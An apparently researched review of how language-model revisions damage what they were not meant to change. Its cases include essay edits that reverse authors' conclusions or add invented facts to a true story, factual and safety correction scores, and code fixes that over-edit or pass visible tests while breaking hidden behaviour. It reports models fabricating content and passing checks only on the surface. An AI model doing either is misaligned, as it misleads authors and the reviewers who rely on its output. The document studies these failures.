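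The students' second drafts are also the wrong baseline for this condition, because the students were responding to all of the feedback. A better baseline would be an expert's revision that corrects only the errors. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) uses expert corrections of this kind on texts by language learners, along with corrections by a specialised minimal-edit system and by GPT-4o mini with an ordinary prompt. It notes that models prompted without limits on their edits routinely mix necessary fixes with optional changes for fluency.

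### A grammar edit that reversed the author's reasoning

The damage is clearest in the essays themselves. One student concluded that introducing self-driving cars gradually would cause lingering tension, and that perhaps America was not ready because the perks did not outweigh the persistent cons. Claude revised this for grammar but reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

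The edit is a regression in the strict sense because it reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the passage now undermines the conclusion it used to support. Claude also removed the "perhaps" and added a claim that the transition phase would last until production costs fell. No grammatical error in the original sentences called for these changes. A complaint about an unclear stance might justify removing "perhaps", but no plausible feedback would ask the student to reverse the comparison.

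Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they give only examples for the student essays, not a count, so it is unknown how often this happens. In one example from their appendix, a student called self-driving cars more of a hindrance than a help. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited this verdict to "the near term" and added support for continued testing. But in another essay, the grammar edit kept the student's wariness and refusal to buy such a car.

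The second essay also shows how a revision can satisfy a critique in the wrong way. The first draft opened with a car crash that injured friends of the student's roommate, weighed the arguments and took no clear position on what society should do. In the second draft, the student argued that society should not popularise self-driving cars, partly because they would eliminate driving jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported the technology's continued development and careful integration. Either version would satisfy a critic who had asked for a clearer thesis, and both would get full marks on a fix-only score, but only the student's own draft shows which side the student was on.

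GPT-5 mini also made up facts about the crash, although the essay was a true story. The student had blamed a windy, slippery road, and mentioned alcohol only as something that can affect drivers in general. The general revision listed impaired judgment among the causes of this accident. The expanded version was supposed to add detail, but it should not have described the trip as if the student had been in the car, laughing and distracted.

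### Voice

Voice is harder to judge than stance, because an expert and an author may want different things. One student began by writing that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but dying because of a computer's mistake is not. After reading the feedback, the student kept the line word for word in the second draft, while GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed "is cool" to "sounds appealing". Informal wording loses marks under the rubric behind the feedback, so the change could count as a small improvement by that standard, but the student might well call it a loss.

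Abdulhai and colleagues asked writers about voice in a separate trial, where people wrote a new essay on whether money leads to happiness. Participants who relied heavily on a model rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people who wrote unaided did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A larger share of their essays was also neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They also let the model write much of the text rather than using it to revise a finished draft.

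Newer models still change an author's style. Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, without giving them a critique, and measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% on average, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made little difference.

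Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The request more than halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only about 10–15%. It backfired in one case, when Claude turned a plain account of messaging a stranger into literary prose and added the line "Something inside me shifted."

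Other evidence suggests that revision by models harms style more than content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that models kept the core content when they polished or rewrote a text, but variation in writing complexity between texts fell by 21–50%. The finding on content doesn't rule out an occasional reversed conclusion, because an average would hide such a rare event.

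One remedy is to separate ideas from wording. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes a button that would rephrase an accepted suggestion in the writer's own style, and a lasting record of which passages came from the model. Another remedy is to let writers edit the text themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their own style. Their edits brought the drafts closer to their unaided writing, but the drafts remained more similar to the model's.

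Authors may also not try very hard to correct a revision. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political questions, and a model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraphs until the text reflected their opinions, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. The others may already have been accurate, but some participants may have accepted text that was only close enough. An author's approval is therefore weak evidence that a revision has kept the author's meaning.

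## Factual and safety corrections scored on more than one attribute

A factual correction can do the same kind of damage as a grammar edit, as when the reviser fixes a date but drops or rewords the sentences around it. Most passages come without a list of requirements, and their writers are seldom available to object. Researchers can instead rate each revision on several attributes, including at least one that the correction wasn't meant to change. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach for factual corrections in *RARR*, which edits a passage written by a language model so that web sources support it. They score the result on attribution (how much of the revised passage the sources support) and preservation (how much of the original survives).

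In an example from RARR's prompts, a passage says that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The model turns the passage into questions, such as how often the nostrils switch, and runs a web search for each one. It then checks whether the best excerpt gives the same answer as the passage. The excerpt gives two hours, so the model identifies the faulty words and changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours". When the answers agree, the model leaves the passage unchanged. The system also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the passage's length.

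### Attribution and preservation

To measure attribution, human raters mark each sentence of the revision as fully supported by the sources or not:

attribution = supported sentences / all sentences in the revision

Preservation has two parts. For the first, raters judge whether the revision keeps the original's intent completely, somewhat or not at all, and only "completely" scores 1. The second is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other.

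preservation = intent (0 or 1) × (1 − edit distance / length of the original)

(If the edit distance exceeds the original length, preservation is zero.) The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

Attribution alone would measure only whether the flaw was fixed, and it would be easy to game. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could score 100% by replacing the passage with any document from the search, since a document always supports itself.

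An earlier editor called EFEC produced a similar result, though it wasn't designed to. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission, said when the commission began and gave the wrong year for its report. EFEC reduced the passage to one sentence, which said that the commission dated from 2014. That sentence is true and gets a full attribution score, but it leaves out the other facts. RARR changed the year of the report from 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest.

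EFEC had the highest attribution after editing on all three test sets, which contained answers to factual questions, chains of reasoning and dialogue replies. On the reasoning passages, it raised attribution from 24.5% to 51.7%, compared with 31.5% for RARR. But EFEC fully preserved the intent of only 6% of those passages, while RARR did so for 93%. Gao and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable, because EFEC was trained only on single sentences and the earlier editors were not designed for this task.

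### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a revision scores 0.95 on attribution and 0.30 on preservation. The plain average is 0.625, which seems acceptable even though the text has lost most of its original content. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, at 2 × 0.95 × 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.456.

The next table applies both formulas to the answers to factual questions. LaMDA is a dialogue model that searches the web and revises its own replies. The no-edit row uses the passages' attribution before RARR changed them, and the hand-edit row comes from 30 passages that Gao and colleagues corrected.

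| Editor | Attribution | Preservation | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.4 | 100 | 67.7 | 52.3 |
| RARR | 43.4 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| EFEC | 48.3 | 10.4 | 29.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 30.4 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 24.9 |
| Pasted source | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Edited by hand | 100 | 88 | 94.0 | 93.6 |

In any weighted sum, including a plain average, a big enough gain on one attribute can offset any loss on another, which is how the pasted source beats both of the earlier editors. Whether editing was worthwhile also depends on the weights. RARR gained 8 points of attribution and lost 17 of preservation, so the plain average puts it below an editor that does nothing. It scores higher than that editor only if attribution gets more than about 68% of the weight.

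The harmonic mean gives the pasted source zero and ranks RARR above no edit, as it also does on the other two test sets. It favours RARR because an improvement to the lower score counts for more, especially when the scores are far apart. With attribution A and preservation P, one more point of attribution makes up for losing about (P/A)² points of preservation. For the unedited passages, that is (100/35.4)², or about eight points.

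Leaving the text unedited still earns a harmonic mean of 52.3, far more than EFEC or LaMDA earns, so an editor's score means little unless it is compared with that baseline. Gao and colleagues also calculate the harmonic mean from averages over all the passages, so an editor that left nine passages alone and overwrote the tenth would still score 90% on preservation.

The score can also rise without any repair if the search finds sources that already agree with the passage. When Gao and colleagues searched with sentences from the reasoning passages instead of questions, the automatic version of the score rose slightly, from 60.0 to 61.2, although editing barely improved attribution. One passage contained the claim that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article with the same claim, so no edit was needed. A neutral question found a newer article that named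 South Carolina, and editing the passage to match it lowered preservation, though neither attribution nor preservation depends on which article is right.

A stricter option is to accept a revision only if no attribute's score falls. This would block the pasted source, but applied strictly, it would also block every correction, because an unedited text has 100% preservation and any edit lowers it. The rule makes more sense for attributes that can be scored separately for the draft and the revision, such as attribution or the number of tests a program passes. For preservation, a minimum score is more practical, and RARR's limit on edit size works like one.

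Noisy ratings make the strict rule even harsher. Suppose a revision leaves five attributes unchanged, but each measured score is independently as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that none falls is one in 32. Allowing small drops solves this, but small real losses can then build up over several rounds.

### What edit distance gets wrong

The hand edits in the table had full attribution but only 88% preservation. They lost the other 12 points by making necessary corrections, because edit distance counts necessary and needless changes alike. The loss grows with the number of errors in the draft. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a passage built on a false premise may need changes so large that their measure would penalise them heavily.

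Edit distance also misses damage that takes only a few characters. A passage correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page advertising repeats on another channel and changed "NBC" to "MeTV", which introduced an error with an edit distance of only four characters. The intent rating doesn't catch it either, because the instructions tell raters to ignore differences in factual detail. The instructions' example of very similar intent is a pair of descriptions of Britain's National Health Service that give its budget as £176.5 billion and £118 billion. That leaves only attribution, which measures agreement with the sources, and these may be wrong or irrelevant.

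In another case, a passage argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged, even though it no longer follows. Correcting the conclusion too would have lowered the preservation score.

In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), a study of a small Microsoft model, human raters generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words but strongly penalised subtle changes to facts or intent. The researchers used these findings to design an automatic judge that scores meaning, invented content, tone, novelty and grammar separately.

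In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) kept RARR's task but replaced its 540-billion-parameter editor with a much smaller model. To train it, they had GPT-3.5 summarise web sources into a correct statement and then insert errors such as wrong dates and swapped names. The small model learned to recover the correct statement using the sources. About 6,000 such examples cost roughly $250. PURR beat RARR on both attribution and preservation on all three test sets, and the harmonic mean of the two scores was 3 to 6 points higher.

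PURR's evaluation is automatic, so it omits the human rating of intent and measures preservation only by edit distance. This favours editors that change the meaning. On the dialogue replies, EFEC scored about ten points below RARR in the original evaluation (31.9 against 41.5), but slightly above it without the intent rating (42.7 against 42.2). EFEC's attribution score is nearly the same in both evaluations, so almost all of the change comes from preservation.

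The PURR evaluation also classifies individual edits, which avoids the problem with averages. An edit is "huge" if preservation is below 0.5, and "bad" if attribution falls by more than 0.1. A bad edit is also "unnecessary" if attribution was already above 0.9. A "good" edit raises attribution by more than 0.3 and keeps preservation above 0.7. On the 150 answers to factual questions, PURR made no unnecessary edits, but this label excludes needless rewordings that leave attribution unchanged.

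### More harmless but less helpful

Safety corrections have the same problem, but with different attributes. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it first to identify what was harmful about its answer, and then to remove the harmful content. The revised answer was that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They ran four rounds of this for each prompt, drawing the instructions at random from a set of 16.

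Bai and colleagues scored the answers with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. One model was trained on comparisons of harmlessness, another on comparisons of helpfulness, and a third on both. People had written the test prompts to provoke harmful answers. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, but the helpfulness score fell.

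Some of that fall was intended. Someone who wants to hack a neighbour's wifi gets less help from the revised answer, and a model trained only on helpfulness may well score the original higher. Like the 12 points of preservation in the hand edits, this part of the loss results from the fix itself. But a revision can also remove safe and useful content, and the helpfulness score doesn't separate the two kinds of loss. The combined score is even less informative here, because it shows no loss.

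Later rounds of revision probably carry more risk of unwanted losses. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of further revisions was less obvious. They also warn that preference scores become less calibrated at high values, so the continued rise in harmlessness scores may overstate the improvement.

Bai and colleagues then trained a new model on the revised answers. To keep it helpful, they added ordinary requests with answers from the original model. In human comparisons, the new model was still less helpful than the original, though also less harmful. Revision may not be the only reason, since the original had an extra stage of training on human preferences.

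### Losses that researchers did not look for

In the systems described so far, the researchers chose the attributes in advance. In the acronym task from Madaan and colleagues, four successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. Pronunciation and spelling rose together, fell together and rose again, while relevance and connotation stayed the same. The third version therefore lost most of the second version's gains without improving on any attribute, although Madaan and colleagues present the task as an example of a trade-off between aspects.

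The researchers chose the version with the highest total, which avoids the third version, but like any weighted sum, the total can hide a loss on one aspect. Madaan and colleagues also looked at errors in a sample of revised chat replies and found that 20% introduced a new problem.

Most researchers who try to improve model-written code don't check for such losses. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies, up to October 2026, of techniques for making code more readable, efficient or secure. The table shows how many measured correctness and how many measured any of those three qualities they weren't trying to improve.

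| Technique | Studies | Measured correctness | Measured an untargeted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises its own code | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Model revises on feedback from tools | 124 | 94 | 12 |
| Several models in different roles | 75 | 66 | 10 |
| All techniques | 628 | 526 | 70 |

Only 11% of the studies could have noticed, for example, that a security fix made the code harder to read. Correctness does better at 84%, but it still goes missing from many of the success stories. Out of 561 reported gains on a target, 257 came with better correctness and 143 with unchanged, mixed or lower correctness, while 161 came with no report on it. (A language model extracted these results and Kadam reviewed them. An independent coder disagreed with about one in five of the recorded directions, so the proportions are approximate.)

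Kadam cites a case in code similar to the pasted source, in which effectively empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index.

Kadam also tested ten techniques on four models. In one of them, programs that scan code for likely faults report up to three warnings per round, and the model revises its code in response. The system keeps a revision only if the code still passes the visible tests and the number of warnings falls, which is a version of the rule that no attribute may get worse. The fair comparison is with a model that spends the same number of calls on four separate attempts and keeps the best one. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5:

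| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Revised on warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Maintainability according to a judge model (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Older short problems solved | 96.4% | 98.1% | 90.2% |
| New contest problems solved | 69.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Tasks in real code repositories solved | 75.2% | 71.9% | 66.2% |

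The revisions left half as many warnings as the best of four attempts, but the judge rated the code lower. The same was true of the other three models. Fewer warnings evidently did not make the code more maintainable in the judge's view, and a score based only on fixes would not have shown this.

The technique lowered correctness for some models and tasks, with no clear effect on others. On the older problems, three of the four models scored 5 to 10 points lower than in a single attempt. Every accepted revision had passed the visible tests, but the hidden tests caught errors that the rule had let through. On contest problems published after the models' training, the technique made no measurable difference to any model. The models may have seen the older problems in training, and a model that already solves 96% of them has little room to improve. On the repository tasks, Opus 5.5 lost 9 points,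 more than chance would explain, while the other three models showed no clear loss.

### Can raters tell the attributes apart?

Separate scores are useful only if raters agree on each attribute and don't just mark a text up or down as a whole. RARR's automatic scores correlated with the human scores at 0.74 for attribution and 0.62 for preservation. But after a pilot phase, only one person rated each passage, so the human scores in the main results weren't checked by a second rater.

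Kadam had two people rate the readability and maintainability of the same code. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's agreement with their average rating was slightly higher, at 0.70. But in another study that Kadam cites, a model's readability scores for Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02).

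A model can also score consistently where people disagree. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a system that revises marketing content and scores it separately for task intent, brand consistency and how well the revision carries out the feedback. Over three evaluations by a model, at least 97% of the scores on each attribute stayed within one point. Two human reviewers agreed no better than chance on both intent and brand consistency (a kappa of zero).

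A kappa of zero can mean that reviewers were confused, but it can also arise when they give nearly everything the same mark. Small samples make kappa even less reliable. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), people rated how well rewritten prompts kept their meaning. Kappa was 0.08 for German and 0.58 for Vietnamese, although raw agreement was the same in both languages. Each figure is based on ten texts.

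Clear definitions seem to help judge models agree with people. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge model choosing between pairs of edited texts matched human preferences 90% of the time with a full rubric and 74% without it. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge agreed with people reasonably well on fluency but less well on whether a text followed its instructions. Most of that gap came from texts that restated the prompt, which the judge accepted and people did not. A rubric could state in one line whether such texts count as following the instructions.

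Good agreement on each attribute doesn't show that raters separate them, because two raters who both like a text may score it highly on every attribute. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) gives weak evidence of this. A judge's coherence scores rose with human ratings of accuracy (correlation 0.63) and of how well an answer preserved nuance (0.67). However, the study compared only five models, and neither correlation is statistically significant. The correlations may also arise because better models are better at all three.

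A more direct test would change one attribute at a time, for example by altering a date in an otherwise unchanged passage, and check whether only the accuracy score changes. PURR's training pairs would suit this test because they differ only in the errors that GPT-3.5 inserted.

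## Bug fixes that rewrite more than the bug

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test bug fixing with known errors, much like those in PURR's training pairs. They had language models insert bugs into working programs, then asked models to fix them. The models were told only that the code contained errors, so they also had to find the bugs. Because the researchers know which lines contain the bugs, they can measure over-editing. In their opening example, GPT-5.2 repairs a faulty binary search by rewriting the whole program, which scores the same on a test suite as fixing only the faulty lines.

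### Inserting a known bug

The working programs come mainly from existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench (tasks that rely on software libraries) and LiveCodeBench (problems from programming contests). For each program, the system randomly picks a type of bug, a set of lines, and whether to add, delete or change one of them. A language model then introduces a realistic mistake, such as a loop that stops one item too early. The bug enters the benchmark only if it makes the program fail its tests. Some programs get as many as four bugs.

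Each bug has to be atomic, which means that its smallest fix is one unbroken run of lines. A one-line bug always qualifies, but longer ones may not. Suppose a model alters three lines and only one of the changes causes the failure. The answer key would then list three necessary edits, and a reviser who changed all three lines would get credit for two needless ones. To prevent this, the system restores every possible subset of the altered lines and discards the bug if any partial restoration passes the tests. (For the longest bugs, of up to 30 lines, it tries only one line at a time, since there are about a billion subsets.)

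The bugs in a program also have to be independent, so that fixing one doesn't change the edits the others need. Otherwise it would make no sense to score them one at a time. The system keeps the bugs at least three lines apart rather than testing for independence directly. This seems to work well enough, as Chai and colleagues estimate that bugs interfered with each other in under 2% of cases.

### Edit precision and bug recall

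Take a program with k bugs. Write |Eᵢ| for the number of lines in the known fix for bug i, and |Ê| for the number of lines the model edited in total. For each bug, a matching procedure finds the model's edits that lie closest to the known fix. The system then builds a version of the program that contains those edits, plus the known fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. Fᵢ is 1 if this version passes and 0 if it fails. The two scores are:

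bug recall = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ) / k

edit precision = (F₁|E₁| + F₂|E₂| + … + Fₖ|Eₖ|) / |Ê|

Recall gives partial credit for fixing some of the bugs, even if the program still fails its tests. For example, if a program has two one-line bugs and a model edits four lines but fixes only one bug, recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.25.

Now suppose that a program has a single one-line bug, and a model edits ten lines and passes every test. Then

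recall = 1 / 1 = 1

precision = (1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1

This formula, applied strictly, also penalises a sensible two-line fix where the known fix has one line. Chai and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, which gives a fix credit for a few extra lines if it needs them. To check whether it does, the system looks for the shortest run of the model's edited lines that still passes the tests. With a tolerance of two lines, the ten-line edit still scores 0.1 if one of its lines is enough to fix the bug. If it solves the problem another way and needs all ten lines, it gets credit for three of them and scores 0.3.

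Precision agrees fairly well with expert opinion. Experienced Python programmers rated how targeted each fix in a sample was, and their ratings correlated with the precision scores at 0.72.

### High pass rates, low precision

Chai and colleagues told nine models to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits. The main benchmark has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs, after they removed the easy ones that at least seven of the models had fixed perfectly. These are the percentages for five of the models:

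| Model | Tests passed | Bug recall | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 71.2 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 71.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 77.2 | 65.8 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. DeepSeek's model came first of nine on tests and eighth on precision. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, but their precision differs by 32 points.

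GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is lower than its pass rate, even though a program should pass only when all its bugs are gone. This is mostly because a heavy rewrite can leave nothing for the matching procedure to pair with the known fix, so a bug that has disappeared still counts as unfixed.

The instruction to make minimal edits did help. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex stayed below 20%.

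A harder test of newer models used 484 programs, nearly half of them from real code repositories, with bugs that mostly span several lines. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of these with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. Someone who has to read every change might prefer Opus despite its lower pass rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus on precision and passed on 85.1%, so a high pass rate doesn't require low precision.

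Chai and colleagues also let models try again on 500 of the programs. In one setting a model could revise a failed program up to three times, and in another it also saw the tests and error messages. Both settings raised pass rates and recall, but in most cases precision stayed the same or fell. An edit counts toward precision only if it fixes a bug, so the later attempts must have added enough unneeded edits to offset the extra fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise system in the setting with tests, at about 50%.

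### When every test still passes

Chai and colleagues inspected passing fixes with full recall and imperfect precision. About two-thirds had changed correct code alongside the bug, much as the models in the essay study reworded sentences when they were supposed to correct grammar. A programmer could reasonably object that an edit which passes every test has broken nothing, and the extra lines may even be welcome. A tenth of the fixes had only added redundant safety checks, and 2% had fixed real bugs missing from the answer key.

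Large changes to whole repositories are even harder to interpret. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and found that agents changed more lines than human developers did. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, 61% of the extra lines were tests and 13% were documentation, and 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, however, 58% of the extra edits were code.

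When a bug fix changes more code than it needs to, someone has to read the extra changes, even if the code passes its tests. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two bugs into each of 400 short functions. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled curves. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

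Zhu and colleagues measure excess edit distance, which is roughly the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that the known fix changes. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing fixes without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one fix easier to review, that fix had the lower excess distance 94.8% of the time. This supports the claim that excess edits make a fix harder to review, although the developers gave only a preference, and nobody timed them or counted the errors they missed.

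Tests cover only part of what a program does, so every line a model rewrites could change something that nobody thought to test. A reviewer is less likely to notice such a change in a long list of changes.

### From over-editing to regressions

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 8,195 passing repairs from five models. One label, contract drift, marked changes to a function's outputs or side effects. It applied to 1.6% of the repairs that were no larger than the known fix, 18% of those with an excess distance over that fix of up to 0.1, and 36% of those at 0.5 or above. In one case, GPT-5.5 fixed a program that logs processor use but also changed the log from one record per line to a single list. The tests passed, but another program that reads the log line by line would probably fail.

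Such a change is a regression only if someone relied on the old behaviour. The labels are also somewhat unreliable, since five models that labelled the same sample agreed only moderately on contract drift (kappa 0.40). The increase with edit size is more convincing than the exact percentages.

Some over-edits also break things that the tests do cover. Chai and colleagues inspected failed fixes that contained some correct edits, and 39.2% of these had repaired every inserted bug but introduced new errors elsewhere. A score that only checks whether the inserted bugs were fixed would miss these regressions. But the figure doesn't measure how often over-edits cause harm, because it leaves out the harmless ones.

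Experiments that make the edits smaller are a better test, because smaller edits should pass more often if over-editing often breaks tested behaviour. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to their prompt to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 model settings, the average excess distance fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for passing the tests and a penalty for excess edits. On programs with one bug each, its excess distance fell from 0.089 to 0.024, but its pass rate rose only from 74.5% to 75.3%. Over-editing therefore seems to cause only a minority of the failures that tests catch, at least in functions of about ten lines.

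Chai and colleagues submitted 216 contest-program fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests to LeetCode, a programming-exercise website whose official judge runs a fuller set of hidden tests. The judge rejected four, which had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted fixes. This fits the idea that heavy rewrites hide errors, but four programs are too few to show it. A rejection can also mean that the fix removed only part of the original bug. And a contest program only has to turn an input into the right output, so it has no log files or other programs that a rewrite could disrupt.

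The evidence is thinnest for large repositories, where untested behaviour matters most. Regressions are common there, and were the most frequent first failure for every coding agent tested in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), but this doesn't show that larger edits cause them. The repository tasks in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* include pass-to-pass tests, which check that working features still work, but the published pass rate combines these with the tests for the bug itself. A direct study would compare small and large fixes for the same bug by how many pass-to-pass tests each one breaks.

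### Fixes that have to spread

An edit can also change too little. RARR corrected a claim about Homer Simpson's fingers but left in place a conclusion that no longer followed. Plans and records have the same problem when one entry depends on another. In *What Else Needs Fixing?*, Kikuta (2026) tested whether models carry a change through to everything that depends on it.

In one task, a user plans a trip that begins on 14 May. Over several messages, the user asks to fly out two days after the trip begins, check into the hotel a day later, and so on, and the model records the resulting dates. The user then moves the start to 17 May, so eight other dates have to move too, including a reminder to call the hotel the day before check-in. If the model changes only the start date, the flight will leave the day before the trip begins. The saved plan doesn't show which dates depend on the start; only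 the conversation does.

The benchmark has 150 such tasks, on material such as invoices, project schedules and software settings, with up to 100 entries each. The model has to output a list of changes, and it succeeds only if the result exactly matches the correct version, so a missed change and an unnecessary one both count as failures. Six models succeeded on 68.3% to 93.0% of the 120 test tasks when given both the plan and the conversation.

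Kikuta also compared ways of using several attempts. Keeping only the changes that appeared in all five attempts lowered the success rate by 13 to 21 points because it discarded correct changes that appeared in only some of them. Accepting every change from any attempt led to many unnecessary edits. Keeping one attempt whole worked better. The most efficient methods produced about three attempts, then either had the model choose one or took the one that differed least from the others. These methods raised the success rate by 2.2 to 9.7 points.

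With most methods, the models missed necessary changes more often than they made unnecessary ones, the opposite of what happened with bug fixes. The output format may explain part of this difference. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a model rewrites the whole program and can easily change other lines along the way, whereas Kikuta's models had to list each change separately. Kikuta's tasks are also tidier than real ones, because GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and every task has a single correct answer, while real users may disagree about which dates should move.

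Edit precision can't detect this failure, because Chai and colleagues define the smallest fix as the fewest edits that pass the tests. If a function has to return a different unit and no test covers the code that uses the result, changing only the function would receive a perfect score. The right target is the smallest edit that keeps the whole program consistent, which may require changes to many files in a repository.

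### Correcting only the faulty region

An ordinary language model writes from left to right. Unless it has an editing tool, it has to write a program out again to change a line in the middle. Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, instead use models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. At each step the model has a guess for every blank, so the whole program is available for checking before it is final. Their method for security flaws works like this:

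1. At a few points during generation, the system fills the remaining blanks with the model's current best guesses.
2. A program analyser scans the result for known kinds of vulnerability and reports where each one is and how to fix it.
3. The system turns the code around the vulnerability back into blanks, or inserts new blanks if the fix needs extra code, and adds the analyser's advice to the prompt.
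4. The model continues filling in blanks, and the code it has already settled elsewhere stays as it is.

Shao and colleagues compared this with giving an ordinary model the analyser's feedback on its program and prompting it to write a new one. They used 108 programming tasks with tests for both function and security. The table shows how many programs that passed a check without correction failed it with correction.

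| Check | Prompted again | Localised correction |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 29.4% | 3.1% |
| Security | 23.1% | 0% |
| Both | 21.7% | 0% |

The counts behind these percentages are small. The percentages and the published net changes imply that prompting again broke 15 of 51 working programs and localised correction broke one of 32. Prompting again also got 16 other programs to work, for a net gain of one. The localised corrections changed a median of 12 tokens, compared with 113 when the model wrote a new program.

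The two methods use different base models of about seven billion parameters, so some of the difference in their results may come from the models. Localised correction also intervenes before the program is finished, so its "regressions" are differences between a run with correction and a run without it. The experiments don't show how well it would repair existing code.

A related method, which uses a trained model to predict whether a program will pass its tests, did even better on two sets of C++ problems. It made 173 repairs and 7 regressions, while prompting an ordinary model again made 26 repairs and 23 regressions. But the ordinary model was supposed to try again only when its program had failed, so it should have left working programs alone. Many of its regressions may therefore be chance differences between separate runs, which would also explain why it made nearly as many regressions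 as repairs.

On the 108 security tasks, prompting again produced a higher share of programs that both worked and were secure, 39.8% compared with 34.3% for localised correction. Localised correction gained slightly more over its base model, which started at 12.0%, compared with 21.3% for the base model used for prompting again. But with ten attempts per task, prompting again solved 68.5% of the tasks and localised correction solved 51.9%.

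## Issue fixes checked by old tests and by maintainers

In a real software project, a user reports that something doesn't work, and a developer or an AI agent responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The bug report is a critique of the existing code, and the patch is the revision. Nobody plants the bugs or writes down the smallest repair in advance, but many projects have a large collection of tests that developers have written over the years and can run again after every change. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses such tests to score patches. It contains 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Several of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that experienced developers checked.

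### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Developers have already fixed every issue in SWE-bench, so the tests can be sorted by comparing the code with and without the human fix:

1. Run the project's tests, including any that came with the human fix, on the old code.
2. Run the same tests on the fixed code.
3. Put the tests that failed on the old code and pass on the fixed code on the fail-to-pass list. These check the fix.
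4. Put the tests that passed both times on the pass-to-pass list. These check for regressions.

An agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the new tests. The benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests on both lists. The issue counts as resolved only if they all pass.

In an invented example, a user reports that a shop's program reads the text "£1,200" as a price of 1. A careless patch deletes every character that isn't a digit.

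| Test | Old code | Human fix | Careless patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£1,200" gives 1200 | fails | passes | passes |
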